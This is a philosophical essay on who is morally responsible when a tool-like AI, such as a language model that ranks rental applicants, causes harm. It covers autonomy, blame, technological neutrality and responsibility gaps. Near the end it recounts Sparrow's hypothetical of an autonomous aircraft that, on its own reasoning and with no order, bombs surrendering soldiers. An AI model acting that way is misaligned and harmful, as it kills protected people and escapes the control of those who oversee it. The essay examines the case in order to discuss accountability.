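# Human responsibility for the misuse of tool-like AI, and the ethics of supervising it

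## What counts as a tool, and what it means to be responsible

An AI system is tool-like when it serves purposes that people set and a person can direct it, check its output and stop it. Examples include a spam filter and a chatbot that drafts letters for someone to sign. Many people think that whoever uses such a system is morally responsible for the result, much as a driver is responsible for where the car goes. This view is attractive, but it overlooks that the companies that build and sell AI systems make choices that users cannot see or undo, and that a person formally in charge of a system may be unable to notice its mistakes.

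If the system cannot answer for anything, the ethical question is which people must, and what they must do to be able to. Answering it requires defining "autonomy" and "responsibility", because each has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### A letting agency and its language model

Suppose a letting agency in England receives sixty applications for a one-bedroom flat. A negotiator pastes the forms into a program that runs on a large language model (an AI system that produces text in response to written instructions) and asks it to rank them. A branch manager must read the ranking before the agency turns anyone down. Landlords' software already uses language models to screen tenants' messages and summarise applications, according to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a paper on dialect bias.

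Four roles matter here. The developer builds or trains the system or supplies it to others. Both the company that trained the model and the firm that turned it into a ranking program are developers. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use for its own purposes. The negotiator is the user, who gives the instructions, and the manager is the supervisor, whose job is to check, correct or stop the system. In a small office the user and the supervisor may be the same person. Engineers sometimes define the user more broadly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count one AI system as the user of another when, for example, a chatbot passes a medical query to a specialist system. To find a person who can answer for the outcome, one has to follow such a chain back to the people who started it or set it up.

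### Three things called autonomy

Operational autonomy is how far a system carries out its task without human intervention. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, takes this usage of "autonomy" from roboticists and sets aside the richer sense the word has in Kant's moral theory. If the ranking program sorts applications while the office is empty, it has more operational autonomy than one that waits for a click after each form.

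A minimal agent pursues goals but cannot be morally responsible. Köhler's standard examples are non-human animals and children. He borrows three conditions for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The system must have states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and it must be able to use both to intervene when the world fails to match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, plausibly meets all three: it tracks the position on the board, has a state that functions as the aim of winning, and selects moves that tend to lead to a win. Köhler notes that the conditions are easy to satisfy. They rest on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role between inputs, outputs and other states, and someone who rejects functionalism may deny that the ranking program has any goals. Klenk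 (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, writes more cautiously that planning and tool use make a system appear goal-directed without implying that it has a human agent's mental states. This dispute makes little difference to the question of who must answer, since neither Köhler nor Klenk treats present systems as moral agents.

A moral agent is a being that can itself be responsible for what it does. This requires moral self-government, the ability to weigh considerations, including moral ones, and act on the result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, treats this weighing and deciding as autonomy in a "positive" sense, in contrast to the "negative" sense of functioning without intervention. The chapter also requires that blame and praise be able to affect a moral agent, in body or mind, because otherwise they have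 no point. It holds that present AI systems lack this capacity but leaves open whether some future machine might have it. The premise that current AI falls short of moral agency is widely shared but not proven. Köhler assumes it without argument and notes that most philosophers writing on the issue agree.

Operational autonomy and moral agency can easily exist without each other. A program may run unattended for a week with no moral understanding. A new negotiator who needs a countersignature on every letter is a full moral agent but has almost no operational autonomy.

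### Why operational autonomy belongs to the deployment

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. They hold the model, the tools and the request fixed and describe five arrangements, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the letting agency, an operator would read the applications herself and ask the program to summarise a reference. A collaborator would share the work with it, perhaps calling former landlords herself. A consultant would comment on the program's plan and draft ranking but could not take over directly. An approver would sign off refusals before they were sent, and an observer would watch a log while the program ranked the applicants and wrote to them.

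Usage data support the same conclusion. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. By default the user must approve each action, but users can switch approval off. The median turn, the stretch of work before the assistant stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas improved capability alone would have produced jumps. Fairly new users let the assistant run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Some systems that combine several agents now run for hours. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, mostly from software work, and they don't show how letting agencies behave. They do support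 Anthropic's narrower conclusion that autonomy depends jointly on the model, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed.

The software around the model also matters. In a separate piece on trustworthy agents, Anthropic lists four layers that shape what an agent does: the model, the harness that runs it, its tools and its environment. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that runs the agent, without running the agent. This approach suggests that autonomy does not depend on the model alone.

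Whether a program is tool-like also depends on how people set it up. If someone at the agency chooses to hide the scores from the manager and send refusals automatically at midnight, nobody can readily check or stop the program, and it becomes less of a tool.

### Kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having played a part in how something came about. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye. The tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be to blame, meaning that she would be a fitting target for disapproval or punishment, whether or not anyone punished her. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as the scientist's duty to check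 her tubes for cracks. A person who neglects such a duty may be to blame for what follows.

The ranking program can be causally responsible for a family losing a flat, but this doesn't show that it is to blame, because causing an outcome and being blameworthy for it require different abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of young children, who can cause harm without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. The manager's duty to read the ranking is a role responsibility, and it exists before anything goes wrong.

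Answerability is the duty to explain and justify to the people affected what happened, whether or not one is to blame. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask the agency for its reasons even if no one did anything wrong. The program can generate reasons, but it cannot owe the applicant an explanation, and a person has to correct those reasons if they are wrong. Philosophers also use the word in narrower senses; David Shoemaker, for instance, ties it to the value judgements behind a person's conduct.

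Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. Since 1 May 2026, landlords and agents in England must not discriminate against prospective tenants who claim benefits or have children, according to Shelter's *Rental discrimination*. The Landlord Law Blog gives the maximum civil penalty as £7,000 and adds that a landlord who refuses benefit claimants as a policy may also face a claim for compensation under the Equality Act if the tenant can show indirect discrimination. Cornerstone Barristers' *Rental discrimination under the Renters’ Rights Act 2025* explains that when several people are responsible for the same conduct, the local authority may fine them jointly, making each liable for the whole sum. Two people may therefore be liable for the same fine even if one is far more to blame.

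### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it. On the usual view, each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John must plausibly be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to him. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Philosophers disagree about how much he must foresee. Some require him to think that Mary might break an arm, others only that someone might get hurt. This difference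 matters a lot for language models, because almost anyone can predict that a model will misjudge some applicants, but hardly anyone can predict which ones.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the gym's operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault. On a strict view, he is to blame only if he knowingly did wrong at some earlier point, for instance by discarding the booklet while fully aware of what might follow. Critics reply that this view would let people escape blame by not thinking. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the danger never crossed her mind. The critics have the better case where a role includes a duty to find out. In the Cambridge chapter's example, a driver who runs a red light cannot plead that she did not know the rule, since knowing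 it is part of being a driver.

The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argue that responsibility requires control over a course of events after it has begun, and that self-learning systems take this control away. The result would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. The Cambridge chapter answers with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the wheel at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. Control over the decision to use something can therefore be enough, though the authors concede that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. The driver was also free to stay at home, whereas a negotiator whose agency bought the program and expects sixty applications ranked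 by lunchtime has less choice. Some of the control that matters therefore lies with the agency.

A responsibility gap is also different from a case in which many people share responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crewman had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design also had faults. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A wrongful refusal by the letting agency would involve a developer, a deployer, a user and a supervisor, so it will probably be closer to this problem than to a true gap.

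### Four ways the ranking can do harm

The simplest case is deliberate misuse. The negotiator tells the program to put parents and benefit claimants at the bottom, and it does. The program has no engineering fault. She knows what she is doing and could easily do otherwise, so both conditions for blame hold.

Careless use involves no bad aim. The negotiator pastes in whole forms, including age, race and nationality, and asks for "the best tenants", and the manager approves the list without checking it. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested a similar case by asking 18 models to rate applications for a one-bedroom flat at $1,500 a month on a scale from 0 to 100. Income, credit score, rental history and references stayed the same, while gender, race, age, citizenship and education varied. On average, the models rated Black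 applicants 1.62 points above White ones, women 0.72 above men, and people with degrees 1.22 above people without. White men without degrees received the lowest ratings, 3.56 points below Black women with degrees.

The gaps are small, the applicants were fictional, and each model rated them one at a time, so the experiment does not show that anyone would lose a home. But in a pile of sixty similar applications, a point or two can decide the order. The negotiator also could not have guessed the direction. A Toronto audit cited in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* found that the rate of positive replies was nearly twelve percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, and one model in Chupilkin's own results marked degree holders down. She would have had to test the program she was using, or leave those details out. Careless use counts as misuse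 when the user should have known that it was unsafe. Good intentions may not protect the agency in law either, since the new letting rules are aimed at indirect as well as overt discrimination, as the solicitors' firm Anthony Gold explains in *The Renters’ Rights Act 2025*.

Now suppose the agency has tested the program and the negotiator has followed the instructions, but the program attributes one applicant's rent arrears to another with the same surname. This is a malfunction in proper use. If nobody at the agency could reasonably have spotted the mix-up, neither the user nor the supervisor meets the knowledge condition, and attention shifts to the developer's duties. The agency still owes the applicant an explanation and a correction. False entries are a known problem in American tenant-screening reports, and *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* points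 out that applicants who receive no notice cannot correct the errors before they apply elsewhere.

Harm can also come from the intended use, with every form read correctly. The same article describes screening tools that use arrest records. An arrest does not show that a person committed a crime, and American police arrest members of racial minorities disproportionately, so the tool shuts out some people unfairly while doing exactly what its makers built it to do. A manager who compares the output with the agency's instructions will find no error. The people to ask are those who chose the criterion, at the developer or at the agency. (Whether the harm also shows that a tool can have values built into it is a separate dispute.)

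Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. The skew that Chupilkin measured is a malfunction if the developer sold the program as a measure of ability to pay, but a harm of the intended use if the developer sold it as an all-round judgement of applicants. An agency that has read his results and keeps pasting in whole forms is careless at best. Many agencies will have had no such warning, since *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reports that no known deployment guidelines require a test for dialect bias before release.

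## Whether tools are morally neutral

An old argument for the user's responsibility starts from the nature of tools. The same knife can peel an orange or kill someone, so whatever is good or bad seems to lie in the use. If the letting agency's ranking program is like the knife, only the people who use it can do wrong with it. Philosophers dispute the premise that tools are morally neutral, but the weaker part of the argument is the step from that premise to the conclusion that only users are responsible.

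### The instrumental theory of technology

The instrumental theory is the view that technologies are means to ends that people choose. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger described it in a 1954 essay as the ordinary understanding of technology. He accepted that it was correct, even of a modern power station, but thought it missed the essence of technology. Andrew Feenberg, a critic of the theory, observes in *On Guns and other Devices* that most people think technologies are neutral and merely serve our goals. He objects that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly.

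The neutrality theory owes much to how engineers describe their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a standard account of design in which an engineer turns a client's needs into a list of functions, then physical specifications, then a blueprint. If the client supplies the goals, the engineer seems to have no part in choosing them, and people tend to blame bad results on users rather than on the technology or its developers. The entry calls this account idealised, because engineers set many design tasks themselves, for instance when they notice something to improve in an existing product. It also reports that most philosophers of technology reject neutrality.

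### The case for calling AI a tool

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, defends the tool view of AI. Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and she explicitly excludes owned people from the term. She claims that having servants is good provided no one is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also claims that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think their robots are persons. She concludes that robots should bear neither legal nor moral responsibility. She adds that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence.

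This last point makes Bryson's case stronger than a comparison with knives would. Nobody wrote a rule for how the program should rank each applicant, but somebody chose its training data and learning method. Matthias and Sparrow would say that such indirect control is sometimes too weak to justify blame, but that would not make the program a moral agent. Bryson's "we" also covers several people. The agency pays for the program, but the developer specified its intelligence, so her argument supports human responsibility in general rather than the user's in particular.

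In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She compares thinking of AI as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. She says an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Her standard is more demanding than Köhler's for minimal agents, so a Go program can be an agent in his sense but not in hers.

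Margaryan also has a practical reason for her view, which is that people who speak of machines as having agency lose sight of whoever designs and controls them. Her proposal is partly about how things ought to be, since she writes that AI should remain under human control. An agency that sends refusals automatically at midnight does not meet this standard merely by calling its program a tool. Margaryan also denies that AI is neutral, which is consistent with calling it a tool. She quotes Simon Lindgren, a writer on AI and ideology, who calls AI a bearer of ideologies, and she warns against depending on the logic that AI tools encode.

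### Pitt's value-neutrality thesis

Joseph Pitt defended neutrality in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". His value-neutrality thesis is that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. He accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but denies that this puts their values in the things. He gives three grounds: nobody can identify values in an artefact by observing it, values are what motivate human action, and all human decisions involve values.

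Pitt illustrates the problem of observation with the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses made them low to keep out buses, and so exclude Black passengers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute this, but both sides of the neutrality debate use the example. Pitt asks where the racism is in the blueprint. It gives numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks either number as a value. An artefact can also mean different things to different people. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

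Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. This makes it even harder to find values in objects, because concrete does not endorse anything.

Pitt's point about decisions comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. Before accepting a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Miller gives the example of engineers considering a cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings, who will demand more proof that it is safe if they care more about safety than cost. Since all decisions work like this, Pitt concludes that calling a technology value-laden amounts to saying that people made decisions about it, which is trivial.

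Pitt also has a moral concern. He thinks people who find values in machines will blame the machines for what they themselves chose to do.

### Values that outlast their makers

Miller replies that artefacts can embody values and that people can identify those values. He proposes that three conditions are together sufficient for an artefact to embody a value: its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it. If the bars have no other reasonable justification, the bench embodies hostility to homeless people.

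Pitt could answer that this test finds values in the planners, because applying it means asking what reasons people had for the bars, and those reasons are not properties of the steel. Miller points out that observation in science also requires theory and deliberation. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would have been little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Miller's point is a good defence of the claim that we can study values empirically, but it does not show that the values are in the bench.

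Miller argues that his claim is not trivial because artefacts last a long time. Attitudes to segregation in America changed enormously after Moses built his bridges, but buses still could not pass under them. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. Pitt could reply that only the bridges' height and its effects have lasted, and that the endorsement was Moses's own. He imagines manufacturers responding to the bridges by selling lower buses, which would remove even the effect.

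Pitt is right that a lasting effect is not the same as a value. But Miller's example, if the history is true, still shows that a technology's design can be judged as well as its use. People who drive under the bridges do nothing wrong, but bus passengers are still shut out, so the wrong lies in Moses's decision about the design.

### Function and intention

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that Pitt is mistaken but thinks some of Miller's arguments fail. Miller argued, for example, that values need not be identifiable because many of them go unnoticed. Heyndels answers that people with the right training can identify things that are hard to notice, much as a programmer could discover from a social network's code whether it favours its owner's posts.

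Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt treats artefacts as mere physical objects. A full description of a hammer must include its function and its makers' intentions. Without them, one could not call a hammer broken, since the laws of physics apply to broken and working hammers alike. Researchers can discover functions and intentions by ordinary means. For example, when historians argue about why Moses built low bridges, they argue about documents and sources. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a bad value if its makers intended it for something morally bad and people mostly use it for that. Sea dikes embody a good value, since people build and use them to protect against floods.

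Heyndels also allows that an artefact's value can change when its main use does. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others used it for that purpose. Heyndels allows for accidents too, since a camera that tracks a white woman's face but not a Black man's may contribute to inequality although nobody intended it to. He understands neutrality as the claim that artefacts cannot embody moral values, so he needs only one counterexample to refute it.

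Pitt could accept that nobody can explain what a dike is without mentioning floods and the people who fear them, and still say that being made for a purpose is a relation between a thing and its makers, just as being a gift is a relation between a thing and its giver. A gift may express the giver's generosity, but the gift itself isn't generous. Heyndels comes close to granting this when he writes that the values in artefacts derive from human intentions or from a culpable lack of awareness. The two then disagree less about the facts than about whether to say a value is "in" a thing or "behind" it.

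Miller insists that the dispute has practical consequences. He cites the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the burning of bodies and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. Miller argues that if such things were neutral, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh the two. This does not follow, because a thing may contain no values and still have only terrible foreseeable uses, and an engineer who knows this has a decisive reason to refuse to build it. Pitt can therefore defend neutrality and still condemn the camps' engineers as firmly as Miller does.

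### Technologies that change the cost of options

The philosopher David Morrow argues that technology is not morally neutral, without relying on the idea that artefacts contain values. John Danaher explains and criticises this argument in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Morrow takes neutrality to be the claim that an invention can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. To refute this, he needs cases in which decent, informed people use a technology and the result is still bad.

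He begins by observing that technologies reduce the time, effort or money that some options require. A woman who lives three hours from New York may go to her local theatre because a trip to Broadway takes nine hours. If a fast train cuts this to five hours, she may go to Broadway instead. Her preferences have not changed, but acting on them now takes less time. Choices like hers are harmless, but others can add up to harm. Industrial trawlers make it easy to catch many fish, and each crew gains by catching more even though the stock may collapse if they all do. Video streaming makes instant pleasure easy to get in comparison with learning an instrument. A technology can also help some people while harming others. Harvesting machines, for example, let large tomato farms produce more, which lowered the price that small farms received.

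Danaher doubts that everyone in these examples is innocent, since a fisherman who knows he is contributing to overfishing deserves some blame. Danaher also worries that Morrow's exception for ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, because people are sometimes to blame for being ignorant. He adds that technologies can change costs for the better, as when cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce agreements not to overfish.

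Peter-Paul Verbeek also rejects neutrality, on the grounds that tools affect the people who hold them. He writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller is sympathetic but notes that people's experiences differ. The rifle he carried for about three years of military service felt to him like a heavy broomstick, whereas the writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, compared it to becoming a superhero. Morrow's argument has the advantage of assuming only that people respond to incentives, so it does not depend on such feelings.

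Pitt could say that a cost is not a value and that no trawler makes anyone fish. He could even accept Morrow's whole argument, because he defines neutrality by what an artefact contains, while Morrow defines it by where the artefact's consequences come from. A trawler might contain no values and still lead decent people to overfish. Morrow therefore doesn't refute Pitt's thesis, but he undermines the way people use it by showing how a bad result can come about without a bad user.

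### Defaults and refusals in a language model

Developers shape the behaviour of language models on purpose. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer typically trains it further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers, which makes some replies more likely. The model acquires defaults, which are what it does unless someone asks for something else, and it learns to refuse some requests. Suppose the letting agency's program scores each applicant out of 100 by default and refuses to rank people by race.

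Under Miller's test, the refusal has a value-laden function if it serves to prevent discrimination. The refusal depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which a computer has to store physically. But the developer may have trained the refusal mainly to avoid lawsuits. If avoiding lawsuits is a separate justification, the test is inconclusive, because it provides only a sufficient condition.

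Heyndels's approach is easier to apply. One would ask what the developer intended the refusal to do and whether it mostly does that. If the developer has published its aims, there is better evidence of what it intended than of what Moses intended. If no developer intended the differences in scores that Chupilkin measured, they are more like the faulty camera.

Pitt would say that fairness and unfairness are not among the model's numbers, and that the values belong to the staff who chose the examples. He may be right, but either way the negotiator did not make those choices. She can change some defaults, for example by asking for a summary of each application instead of a score, but refusals are usually harder to change. Miller's point about longevity matters less here, since a developer can replace a model far more easily than a city can its bridges. It matters more that the negotiator cannot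 retrain the model on the afternoon when she has sixty forms to rank.

Morrow also describes a harm that no single agency would notice. Once a score is available in seconds, reading sixty forms seems slow, and a well-meaning manager may rely on the score. If most agencies in a town use the same model, one family could come near the bottom of every list, while each agency would see only its own refusal. The developer is better placed to find the pattern, and it also chose the default that made relying on scores so easy.

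### From neutral tools to responsible users

Even if Pitt is right that the ranking program contains no values, it doesn't follow that only the negotiator is responsible for a bad outcome. That would follow only if using a neutral thing were the only way to do wrong with it, which is false. A shopkeeper does something wrong by selling a knife to a man who has just announced that he will stab his brother. So does a developer who sells a program as reliable while knowing that it confuses applicants with the same surname. Both sales are wrong because of what the seller knew and could have done differently.

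Pitt's own premises support this conclusion. If every decision involves values, so do the decisions to train a program in a certain way, to advertise it and to sell it to a particular customer. Saying that "people kill" does not settle which people are responsible. Miller notes that weapons companies appeal to neutrality to escape responsibility for what their weapons do. He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. This is a bad excuse even if buildings and weapons are neutral, because Speer and the companies made their own choices.

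The opposite inference, that value-laden design makes the user innocent, also fails. The death camps are the critics' clearest example of artefacts with evil designed into them, and nobody thinks their design makes the people who ran them less guilty. Likewise, if the negotiator tells the program to put parents at the bottom of the list, she is to blame even if its developer had already skewed it against them. Heyndels says that humans remain the proper targets when we hold someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a technology can be value-laden, because it invites some actions and hinders others, without being a moral agent. Pitt's fear that critics of neutrality will end up blaming machines is therefore a good reason to avoid careless talk, but not to accept his thesis.

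The design of a tool can still affect how much we should blame its user. If the developer hid a skew against parents and the negotiator had no reason to suspect it, she may have an excuse. But she would have the same excuse for an undetectable mix-up of surnames, which reflects no value. And if the developer had told her about the skew and shown her how to switch it off, she would have no excuse, even though the design would reflect the same value. Her excuse depends on a lack of knowledge or control, whether or not the program is neutral. Blaming the developer more need not mean blaming the negotiator less, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

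The dispute about neutrality affects how we may criticise a product. Someone who finds that the ranking program puts parents last can call the program itself discriminatory if Miller and Heyndels are right. If Pitt is right, she should criticise the developer's decisions instead, but she can demand the same repair. Neither view settles how responsibility is divided among the developer, the agency, the negotiator and the manager. Showing that the user is responsible requires an argument about the user. Köhler offers one that starts from what it means to use something as an instrument, and it does not depend on whether tools are neutral.

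## Responsibility for using an agent as an instrument

People have long used dogs, horses and cattle for their own purposes. When one of these animals hurts someone, we know roughly how to decide which person is responsible. Köhler thinks the same reasoning works for AI. He limits his claim to moral responsibility for harmful outcomes, leaving aside both liability and credit for good results.

### Dogs, machines and a five percent risk

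Köhler takes the idea of supervised agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. A supervised agent pursues a goal within a limited domain and according to certain rules, under someone who can stop it or take over. The letting agency's ranking program fits this description as long as the branch manager can halt it and rank the applicants herself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Current AI systems are minimal agents, which pursue goals but cannot be morally responsible.
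2. The agency they have is supervised agency.
3. People already use other supervised minimal agents, such as police dogs, as instruments.
4. When such an animal does harm, familiar norms about care, control and knowledge settle which people are responsible.
5. Nothing that distinguishes AI from these animals changes how we should find the responsible people.
6. So norms of the same kind settle who is responsible when people use AI as an instrument.

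The claim that nothing relevant distinguishes AI from a police dog needs the most support. Köhler imagines someone who can achieve a goal with either a dog or a machine that behaves partly at random, each with a five percent chance of harming an innocent bystander. The dog has goals and the machine has none, but this seems to make no difference to the person's responsibility. Köhler says he has no space to argue for this in general and relies on the example to make it plausible. It does so fairly well, because if the person does anything wrong, it is exposing a stranger to that risk, which is the same in both cases.

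The example also makes his conclusion less dependent on a theory of mind than it first appears. We can compare the ranking program to the dog if we think it has goals, or to the machine if we think it has none, and the negotiator is equally responsible either way.

However, the example stipulates the risk, whereas real users often have to guess it. Police forces have a lot of experience with dogs, but nobody at the letting agency knows how often the program misreads a form unless someone has tested it. Taking care therefore includes finding out how often it makes mistakes.

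### Duties of trainers and handlers

Köhler's norms apply to the people who supply an instrument as well as those who use it. Someone who trains police dogs for sale must train them well enough for the job and make sure that handlers can control them. If the dogs are dangerous, she must reduce the danger, warn the buyers and make sure they know how to handle the dogs. She must also check, to a reasonable degree, that she has done all this. If she neglects these duties and something goes wrong, she is responsible. AI designers have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over what they make than a trainer has over a dog.

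Handlers have their own duties. They must protect bystanders and never set a dog on innocent people. They must also know the risks, make sure the dog's training suits the task, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. The negotiator is in a similar position. If she turns off the program's date-of-birth check and it then confuses two applicants with the same name, she can't blame the developer for the missing check.

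The comparison with dogs suits some AI products better than others. A trainer prepares a police dog for a known job, but the company that trained the language model did not prepare it specifically to rank tenants. Other customers may use the same model to write poems or summarise contracts. The firm that turned the model into a ranking program is mainly responsible for making sure that it can rank tenants. If the agency had adapted a general chatbot itself, that responsibility would fall mainly on the agency.

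Köhler concedes that philosophers and computer scientists still have to work out exactly what the norms for AI require. We can learn from his argument where to look for the responsible people, but not how many of the sixty forms the manager has to read.

### Whether people and AI act together

Nyholm draws a different conclusion from supervised agency. He thinks that a person and the AI system under her supervision act together, so that we should look to theories of joint action to find out who is responsible. He discusses three cases:

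- **Driver:** A person travels in a car on autopilot. She supervises the car and would take over or give it new instructions if necessary.
- **Company:** A person travels in a car whose makers monitor its performance and regularly update it to suit their own preferences about how it should drive.
- **Adult/Child:** An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child has the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary.

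The adult is responsible for the robbery even though the child does most of it. Nyholm thinks the same explanation applies to the supervising driver and the car's makers.

Köhler accepts these verdicts but rejects the explanation. Two people who happen to walk next to each other are not going for a walk together. To do something together, people need a shared intention, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Köhler uses the account by Michael Bratman, which he considers Nyholm's best chance. Suppose that Anna and Ben want to paint a house. On Bratman's account, they share the intention to paint it if and only if:

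1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and Ben intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions and in accordance with them, through detailed plans that fit together.
3. All this is common knowledge between Anna and Ben.

The car in Driver can do its job without any such intention. It may intend to reach an address while the passenger intends to use it to get home, and neither has to intend that they drive home together. Supervised agency is therefore not enough for joint action. Köhler adds that other well-known accounts help Nyholm even less. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other, and a minimal agent cannot have obligations. John Searle thinks intentions of the form "we intend" are a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes machines.

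Nyholm could reply that he means a hierarchical kind of joint action, like that of an officer and a soldier. In Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account to such cases, the subordinate intends to adopt the superior's orders as part of his own plans. But both must still intend that they act together. Like the car, the ranking program doesn't need to intend this, since it only has to produce a list.

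The two philosophers hold the same people responsible in all three cases, so they disagree mainly about why those people are responsible. Köhler also points out that the questions Nyholm uses to find the responsible person are ones we would ask about an instrument. Nyholm asks who is supervising the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. In the letting agency, different questions have different answers. The negotiator starts the program, the manager can stop it, its settings reflect the preferences of the developer and the agency, and perhaps only the developer understands it. More than one person can therefore use the program as an instrument and answer for it.

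### The case for a responsibility gap

Köhler's norms presuppose that somebody has enough control over the instrument to be responsible for it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that often nobody has that much control over machines that learn.

He begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do in normal use and so let the operator control them. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are not part of normal use. This way of assigning responsibility fails when a machine changes its behaviour after the sale, because no manual can specify what it will learn.

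Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns from the movements of its passengers. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had adjusted its own settings and that nobody could have predicted this wait. The manufacturer also could not have removed all errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Similarly, a robot pet might learn that galloping saves battery power and then run into a small child.

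Matthias thinks human supervision, the obvious remedy, is often impossible. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Other machines work too fast for a human supervisor or use information the supervisor lacks. He also thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society will therefore face more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

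The ranking program may not learn anything after the agency installs it, but part of the argument still applies. Matthias points out that a neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that people cannot interpret directly, so developers can only test it and observe the results. A language model is a neural network, which helps explain why even its developer can hardly predict which applicants it will misjudge.

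In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) explains why such a gap would matter morally. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nobody ordered the attack, and there was no targeting error. The aircraft had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, but Sparrow finds it unsatisfactory to charge the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. He thinks that nobody else can be responsible for an action to the extent that it stems from an agent's own ends, so the people behind a machine become less responsible as it becomes more autonomous.

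Sparrow holds that we owe it even to our enemies to have someone take responsibility for killing them, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

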